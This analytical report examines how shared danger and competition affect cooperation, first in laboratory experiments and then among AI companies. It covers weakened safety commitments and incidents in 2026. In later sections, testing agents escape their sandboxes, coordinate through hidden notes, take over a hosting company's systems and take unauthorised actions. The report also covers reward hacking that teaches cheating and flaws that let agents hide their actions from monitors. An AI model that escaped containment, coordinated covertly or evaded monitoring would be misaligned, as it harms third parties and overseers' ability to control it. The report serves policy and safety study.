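Other experiments have found that a threat can increase cooperation, leave it unchanged or reduce it. In *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three decided how much to contribute to a common good while under threat of electric shocks. They took advantage of one another less than people who faced no threat, and cooperation in their groups stayed higher over time. In an exploratory analysis, people who were already inclined to help others accounted for much of the effect. The result counts against the idea that any continuing threat wears cooperation down, but a laboratory experiment cannot show what happens after months of danger.

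Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, found no effect in a much larger experiment. They recruited 1,280 American adults online and put them in groups of 40. Participants could give up to 20 of their points to a project that benefited the whole group. Some groups faced no danger. In others, each person had a 2.5 per cent chance of losing 40 of their 60 points. The loss could hit people independently, everyone at once, or exactly one member of the group.

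People who faced no danger gave an average of 11.8 points. Those who faced one gave slightly more, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 points, so a big effect is unlikely.

Contributing could not make the loss less likely in this experiment, whereas in Szekely and colleagues' game it could prevent the loss. Each person also decided only once, so no norm had time to develop. The result suggests that a small background danger does not by itself make people more generous, but it provides little evidence about dangers that people can prevent or reduce.

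Scarcity may also change how people respond to a shared danger. Miao, Liu and colleagues found in *Unity or Estrangement Under Crises* that the threat of pandemics and earthquakes led groups to cooperate more with one another when people thought resources were plentiful, but that the effect was weaker when they thought resources were scarce. AI companies compete for computer chips, electricity and a small number of experienced researchers. If they respond as the participants did, a shared danger may increase cooperation between them less than it would in an industry with plentiful resources.

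### A threat to the group or to oneself

Weisel and Zultan (2021), in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, offer an explanation for some of these differences. They argue that people help their group when they think the group is in danger, but look after themselves when they think they are personally in danger. People can see the same event either way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most Americans rallied behind their president, but those with personal ties to the victims were less likely to do so.

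Their evidence includes an experiment in which members of two conflicting groups could contribute to help their own group at the other's expense. The researchers described the same pay-offs to different people in two ways. Some instructions compared the two groups' total contributions, so that the other group seemed to threaten the player's whole group. Among people inclined to help others, 55 per cent then contributed, compared with 33 per cent in a similar game without conflict. Other instructions explained how each contribution by the other group would reduce the player's own earnings. With this wording, conflict lowered contributions from 61 to 31 per cent.

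An AI accident could similarly look like a danger to the whole industry or to one company. A laboratory that fears for the industry might share what it knows with its competitors, while one that fears lawsuits and losing customers might share as little as possible. The experiment involved individuals and small stakes, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that how executives describe an accident to their staff could affect what the staff do next.

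Theorists also disagree about whether danger should produce cooperation. Weisel and Zultan, citing De Jaegher and Hoyer, write that some evolutionary arguments about cooperation in conflict do not extend to natural disasters. The collective-risk game shows one way a harsher environment could either encourage or discourage cooperation. If the loss becomes more likely, each player has a stronger reason to give, but the loss could also become harder to prevent. Suppose the threshold rises from 300 to 480 points, so that a player who gives an equal share of 80 keeps 20. At 90 per cent risk, this is still better than the 10 points she can expect from giving nothing. At 60 per cent risk, it is worse than the 40 she can expect, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. More capable AI models may make the environment harsher in both ways, because they could do more damage and take longer to test.

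### Does cooperation rise and then fall?

The idea that a shared danger first strengthens a norm and then wears it down combines findings from several studies. Szekely and colleagues found stronger norms under higher risk, but the clearest erosion came after the risk had fallen. Sabin and colleagues found a decline while the shared risk continued, but they had no comparison group with less to lose, so they could not tell whether the danger had made people more cooperative to begin with.

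Research on natural disasters, according to Weisel and Zultan, finds that communities usually help one another at first and then become disillusioned as support falls away. But the worst of the danger has often passed by then, and people may withdraw because they are exhausted or have their own homes to repair. The full sequence is plausible, and a laboratory would be unwise to assume that its staff's concern after an accident will last. These studies give no reliable estimate of how long it would.

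### Sharing a risk without racing for a prize

The people in these studies also had clearer information than AI laboratories do. In the collective-risk game, players knew the exact chance of a loss, saw what everyone in their group had given, and could work out that a fair share was 50 points. They also experienced losses often. Judging by the figures for low risk, a group would have lost everything in about three rounds out of ten. A laboratory can skip tests for years without a disaster, and it cannot easily see how thoroughly its rivals have tested their models.

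The more important difference is that the members of these groups were not racing each other. A borrower who paid less than her share kept some money but didn't win anything from the other members. In most of the experiments, people also had nothing to gain from finishing ahead of others in their group.

Bilancini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Corazzini and Sugden, that came somewhat closer. People played for 25 rounds, with a 67 per cent chance of losing what they earned in each one. They contributed more when the whole group kept or lost its earnings together than when each person's luck was independent. When only one member could keep their earnings, contributions were about the same as with independent luck. A shared fate seems to have helped, and having a single winner removed that benefit. But the chance of losing was fixed, so players could not improve their odds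 by contributing less, as a laboratory might by cutting its tests short.

Suppose we add a race to the collective-risk game, in which the player with the most points left wins a prize. Players who tie share the prize, and everyone loses it if disaster strikes. If the other five players each give 50 points and the risk is 60 per cent, the sixth does better to give nothing once the prize is worth more than about 43 points. At 90 per cent risk, giving 50 remains her best reply however large the prize is, because a guaranteed sixth of it is worth more than a 10 per cent chance of the whole.

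A rushed AI release probably carries a much lower risk than either version of the game, but careful testing also costs a company much less than half of what it has. Suppose instead that a fair share costs only 5 points and that one player's failure to give it creates a 10 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. Without a prize, each player should give her share if the others do, but a prize of 7 points is enough to make keeping it the better choice.

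## How did laboratories' safety commitments change under competition up to mid-2026?

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises to pause work on dangerous models, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is a non-profit that has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk. Competition between the four companies was close in those years, but the models, the law and the companies' experience of testing also changed, and any of these may have contributed.

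Published policies show exactly which words changed, but seldom why. Press reports describe what happened inside the companies, but they usually rely on anonymous staff who may have seen only part of it. Company statements give reasons that outsiders can rarely check.

### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

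Leike had seen the decisions first-hand, though he was also in a dispute with the people he criticised. He complained about how the company divided its resources. Competition may explain why products came first, but a company with a very popular product has good reasons to favour it even without rivals.

OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model the same month, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The date suggests that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google, but a fixed date can compress testing even without a rival, as NASA's February 2004 target did.

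### From months to days

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but more recently sometimes got less than a week, and it attributes the word "reckless" to a current tester. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives the same account, but all three articles repeat the Financial Times's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

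OpenAI agreed that its tests had become shorter, but not that they had become worse. It told the newspaper that automation had made them more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

If a dangerous ability takes one team of testers 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of success every day, the team has a 95 per cent chance of finding it in six months but only 11 per cent in a week. Ten such teams working independently would have a 69 per cent chance in a week. Automation could make up much of the lost time if it works like extra teams, but it would help less where a discovery depends on one person's idea or a long experiment. A tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

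Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical. The imaginary laboratory that wrote a memo about its untested final version started the same way, although OpenAI may well have been right about its models.

Two pieces of evidence come from named organisations rather than anonymous staff. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's new o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools. A year later, OpenAI disclosed in its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to say how its outside tests related to its internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

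Competition likely led to the shorter tests, but a change in the technology probably contributed. Four days after the newspaper report, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. More releases leave less time to test each one unless the company hires more testers. OpenAI could still have improved a model monthly and released it only twice a year, but competition gave it a reason to release more often.

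### Building Codex in seven weeks

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year, helped to build Codex, an AI agent that writes software. In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025), he wrote that a team of about 17 went from the first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks, working late most nights and at weekends. He saw the industry as a race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The pace had not slowed by October 2026, when KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* quoted David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, as saying that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks".

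French-Owen wrote that more people worked on safety at OpenAI than outsiders assumed, mainly on practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that the company published too little of this work. He credited the speed to small teams that could act without waiting for permission, and he did not describe skipped tests. His essay is therefore good evidence of haste but weak evidence that haste harmed safety. He was also one engineer on one product, and he left on good terms.

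OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during his year there, which may matter more for safety norms than the late nights. New staff learn what is normal from the launches they see, and most of the company's employees had never known a slower pace there.

### Late and missing safety reports

Laboratories normally release a major model with a model card or system card, a report on the model's tests, dangers and limits. In 2025, they published several of these reports late or not at all.

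Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a report once the model was generally available. Google published a short model card about three weeks later. Critics said it lacked detail, and in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

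Google called its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", although the public could already use the model. The label had much the same effect as NASA's decision not to record the October 2002 foam strike as an anomaly. Both classifications postponed work that would otherwise have come first.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, though they worked for its competitors. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release. OpenAI itself released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

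A late report prevents outsiders from judging the safety tests before people start using the model, though the tests themselves may have been done on time. Competition plausibly encourages the delay, since a product can win customers on its first day and a safety report seldom wins any. But none of the companies gave rivalry as its reason, and a team may also postpone the report because it is tired after a launch.

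Openness also declined more widely. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. University researchers compile the index from what companies disclose about their models. Part of the fall comes from changes in measurement, because the researchers had added new criteria and several companies, including xAI, which scored 14.

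### How the frameworks changed

The safety frameworks allow a closer comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic published both the old and the new wording:

| Subject | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Release by OpenAI | December 2023: only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards | April 2025: models with High capability too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
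| Further development by OpenAI | Only models that score "high" or below after safeguards | A halt at Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Persuasion and political manipulation | One of the framework's main risk categories at OpenAI | Left to OpenAI's other policies |
| Pausing at Anthropic | September 2023: a pause if adequate safeguards are not ready before the next capability level | February 2026: no general pledge to pause; whether to delay depends partly on competitors |

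OpenAI's release rule changed less than it might appear from the table. Under the 2023 version, a model that was highly dangerous without safeguards could still be released if the safeguards brought its score down to "medium". The new rule replaces this score with a judgement by an internal Safety Advisory Group about whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can reject that judgement.

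### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A new section on "marginal risk" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said the last condition was meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

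Whether a careless rival makes such a change harmless depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and OpenAI's has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 10.9 per cent. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 3 per cent, the combined chance rises to 12.7 per cent. The increase of 1.8 percentage points is almost as large as the 2-point increase there would be without the rival.

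The argument is stronger when the danger comes from criminals who can choose between models. If OpenAI's model refuses to help a criminal who can get the same help from the rival's model, OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent little. They still matter if OpenAI's model gives better help, and they matter a great deal if the danger is that the model itself escapes from a test environment. The condition about overall risk should rule out relaxing safeguards in those cases, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

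Critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). The clause requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the other developer, but this does not fully address the fear of a race to the bottom, because the comparison is with the least careful company. If several laboratories adopted the same clause, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level.

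Competition clearly shaped this clause, since it takes effect only when a rival acts, but competition explains less of the wider revision. OpenAI gave four reasons for those broader changes: more capable models would need planned safeguards, frequent releases needed faster tests, sharing ideas had become useful as the number of laboratories grew, and the company had learned from experience. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not meet its new definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). A company that wanted less work would also have welcomed that decision, and readers cannot tell from the text which motive came first.

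### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of dangerous capability.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that commitment. The policy now separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause. In return, the company promised to publish a roadmap of its safety work and regular risk reports, some of which will have outside reviewers.

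Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's strengths and weaknesses. One weakness was the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, spoke more directly about rivals, telling TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

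This reasoning follows the same logic as the earlier example of two racing laboratories, in which one laboratory slowing down alone did little to prevent a disaster. But the example leaves out how a pause might affect others. A well-known company that stopped and explained why could alarm governments, customers and its competitors' staff. The value of Anthropic's old pledge depended largely on that effect, and nobody knows how strong it would have been.

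A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME he feared that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Vaughan found that kind of gradual acceptance of danger at NASA. Defenders of the revision can reply that the old pledge was never fully binding, because earlier versions had allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

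The evidence that competition was a cause is strongest for this change, because the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. Competition was probably not the only cause. GovAI points out that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that could once revise a promise without much consequence may now face legal penalties for breaking it, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer softer wording even without rivals.

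Version 3.0 gives no clear result on Barkett and colleagues' test for telling learning from normalized deviance, because it loosened the wording on pauses but tightened the reporting duties. Anthropic also began revising the policy much more often. It lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026, compared with only three in the twenty months after it first adopted the policy. Frequent revision could mean faster learning, but it also makes it harder for staff to know which rules apply.

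Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from their promises to pause, according to the institute's reviewers. One reviewer saw the same weakness in all the developers' frameworks, which do not require a company to apply its rules strictly if its competitors do not. The laboratories may have copied one another or separately reached the same conclusion in the same market.

### When laboratories chose more caution

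Laboratories also applied some safeguards that their rules did not clearly require. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and similar weapons, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. Both times, it applied the safeguards while saying that it lacked definite evidence that the model had crossed the High threshold.

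These decisions are evidence against the claim by Barkett and colleagues that people who urge caution at AI companies now have to prove the danger. In these cases, doubt was enough for companies to add safeguards. But it did not stop a release, since each company announced the precaution on the day it launched the product. Under competition, companies may be more willing to adopt safeguards they can add to a launch than those that would delay it.

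Anthropic went further with Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In spring 2026 it restricted access to the model instead of putting it on general sale, and it did not release a safeguarded successor to the public until June. The decision must have cost some revenue. It also fits the theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with a large lead can take precautions that would make a team barely ahead fall behind. If that explains the decision, Anthropic might not be as cautious in a closer race.

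Laboratories kept some commitments even when doing so lost them business. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. From 2024 to 2026, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

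The AI Safety Index tries to compare all of this on one scale. For the edition of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades:

| Company | Score out of 4.3 | Grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) |
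|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so scoring 0.12 higher in one of the six areas would have kept its grade at C+, and the institute still gives it a C+ in one sentence of its text. The institute had also added two indicators and a panel member since the winter. The gap between the top three and the bottom three is far too large for these factors to explain.

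The panel found that the companies were more alike in what they left out. None had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined. Such a trial measures how much more harm people could do with a model's help than without it. It needs volunteers and usually takes weeks, so it is an obvious step to drop when releases come quickly, though its cost would deter some companies even without a deadline. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

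The index relies mostly on public information, and the institute has to assume that official reports are true. The institute admits that it cannot easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. A laboratory that publishes an excellent framework but skips tests without disclosing it could score better than a careful laboratory that publishes nothing.

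Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's own aims. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can run and modify models themselves and add their own safety controls. This criticism is fair for some of the tests, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

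Public grades could in principle make competition improve safety, much as analyst coverage seems to have reduced injuries at some companies. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the laboratories. Five of the nine companies answered it. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition.

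## How did laboratories respond to the incidents of summer 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Nine days after OpenAI acknowledged this, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work, delayed models and introduced new rules, but kept releasing products.

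### The attack and the three breaches

To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI gave them hacking tasks with the usual protections switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck began leaving notes for one another on an internal service their separate environments shared. They also used the service to reach the internet and look for answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was behind most of this activity.

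The fullest account comes from OpenAI, which has reasons to present its conduct well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides a partial check on that account. The three investigators, from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board.

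Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models did not have to escape to reach the internet, because the tests ran in another company's environment, where someone had left a connection open by mistake. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks they may have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet and also took unauthorised actions.

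### Why nobody was watching

Both companies had relied on the test environment to contain the agents. OpenAI had checked its environment beforehand, but the agents found previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", and that layer was a configuration someone else had set up.

The companies had a good reason to switch off some protections, because they could not measure a model's hacking ability if it refused hacking tasks. But this does not explain why they left tests unmonitored, since monitoring a model need not change its score. OpenAI already used automated systems to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run them on these tests. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

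OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

Other internal uses also had weaker protection than the public products. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026. METR estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. In Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026), Alan Chan of GovAI suggests that missing safeguards and too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the incidents, though he does not say which.

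It is harder to say whether haste was a cause. OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a rival when it explained the attack, but a company has little reason to volunteer that. Anthropic came closer to citing haste when it wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn, faster than it could vet them. Reviewers also dismissed some automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

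Anthropic suspects that these faults contributed to its incidents, because a task that a model can complete only by cheating may teach it to cheat. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers deliberately used a much worse set of tasks than Anthropic normally uses in training.

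### The warnings at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report on the incident allows a fairly detailed reconstruction:

1. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission.
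2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator access.
4. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the following day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

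The leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board, or did not understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. This looks like what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because the knowledge stayed with one team while another decided whether to resume.

The 27 June advice also provides some of the evidence missing from Barkett and colleagues' argument about normalized deviance, because staff had seen a smaller containment failure and let the work continue. But one decision does not show that they had grown used to such failures. They may have thought the activity was harmless, or that the environment would still contain it. A fair judgement would also require knowing how many other alarms they received that month.

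### How long disclosure took

OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but disclosed the attack quickly once it knew. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alarm about activity in OpenAI's internal systems started the investigation that connected that activity to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

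Anthropic took much longer to notice its breaches. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest breach occurred in April, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar's office argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI's announcement prompted its search, which is a good reason to disclose incidents even when doing so is embarrassing. Anthropic published its findings within a week of starting the search.

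OpenAI was slower to report a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the case in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

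### What would count as erosion?

If a shared danger first strengthens safety norms and then wears them down, the months after these incidents should eventually show the second half of that pattern. A pause that ends tells us little, because a pause is meant to end. The following would count as erosion:

- a company ends a measure without meeting the condition it had set for doing so;
- a rule that it introduced as permanent lapses;
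- it responds more weakly to a later incident that is about as serious.

The hypothesis would lose support if laboratories ended measures only after their conditions had been met, kept the new rules, and responded at least as strongly to later incidents.

### What stopped and what went on sale

The table lists the main measures alongside the models OpenAI and Anthropic released. The 28 August restart date comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

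| Date in 2026 | Safety measure or restart | Model released |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the hacking test; over the next nine days it shuts down the model family behind most of the attack | |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI has paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run stays on hold | |
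| 28 August | OpenAI restarts preparations for release by beginning the run it had held back | |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic has paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and some training for several weeks | |
| 1 September | OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra, at first to selected customers |
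| 20 September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models after one reaches the internet | |
| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | |
| 17 November | | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January | |

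Anthropic began reassigning 150 engineers in April because it thought its exposure to attackers was growing faster than its defences. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrongly presents the reassignment as a response to the July attack. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. In July, Anthropic found that the effort had missed the outside tests in which its models had broken into other organisations, so the criteria had been incomplete.

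A lot of work also continued during the pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI kept running smaller training runs and working on customer products during its summer pause. The pause therefore affected future models more than current sales.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra differed from other responses because it delayed a product. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is an important exception because laboratories had previously seemed more willing to add safeguards to a launch than to postpone one. It also happened while a close rival was releasing models.

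### Did the companies meet their own conditions?

| Measure | Stated condition for ending it | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Smaller runs provide more evidence that models behave as intended | Ended 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Confidence that it has additional safeguards | Ended 1 October, after tests and repairs |
| Anthropic's pause on outside hacking tests | New safety practices in place | Ended by 31 August |
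| Anthropic's pause on risky training environments | Manual review, or a better automated monitor, for those still paused | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Satisfactory progress on security | Due to end in January |

Outsiders have almost no way to check whether OpenAI met its August condition, because the company never specified how much evidence would be enough. On 26 August it wrote that the large run was still on hold, and it started the run two days later. OpenAI may have had enough evidence by then, but it could also have started the run to meet a deadline.

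Before restarting after the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which OpenAI fixed. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's new offline set-up for this work. OpenAI itself decided when it was confident enough to restart.

In a limited outside review between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. They found several flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that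 affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. OpenAI released it seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was enough time to fix some problems. But outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had improved the model or relaxed the standard.

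### The rules that became permanent

Several of OpenAI's changes outlasted the pauses. It no longer gives models live internet access in frontier training. It also requires its systems to monitor the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for this monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. The monitoring will need this computing power every month, so a company might later be tempted to cut it.

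The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds. The software that runs a model needs Control Room's permission to produce more output. If Control Room fails, it blocks the models. This rule already applied to frontier research in November. Every task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough.

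According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that safety cases slow its releases. OpenAI set out these protections in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, by then describing them as part of normal development, from research to release, rather than as emergency measures.

OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof for serious alarms. In June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop a test that had set one off. Under the new rule, teams should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the opposite of NASA's approach before Challenger's last launch, when engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

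The written rule could stay the same, though, while a tired team started calling alarms false without looking closely. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed some correct warnings this way. A system that stops work automatically depends less on people's motivation, but somebody still has to decide which alarms should trigger it.

Anthropic's new rules mostly concern outside testers, who must confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, monitor the model throughout, and check that each task has a solution. The last rule addresses a problem at OpenAI, where 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

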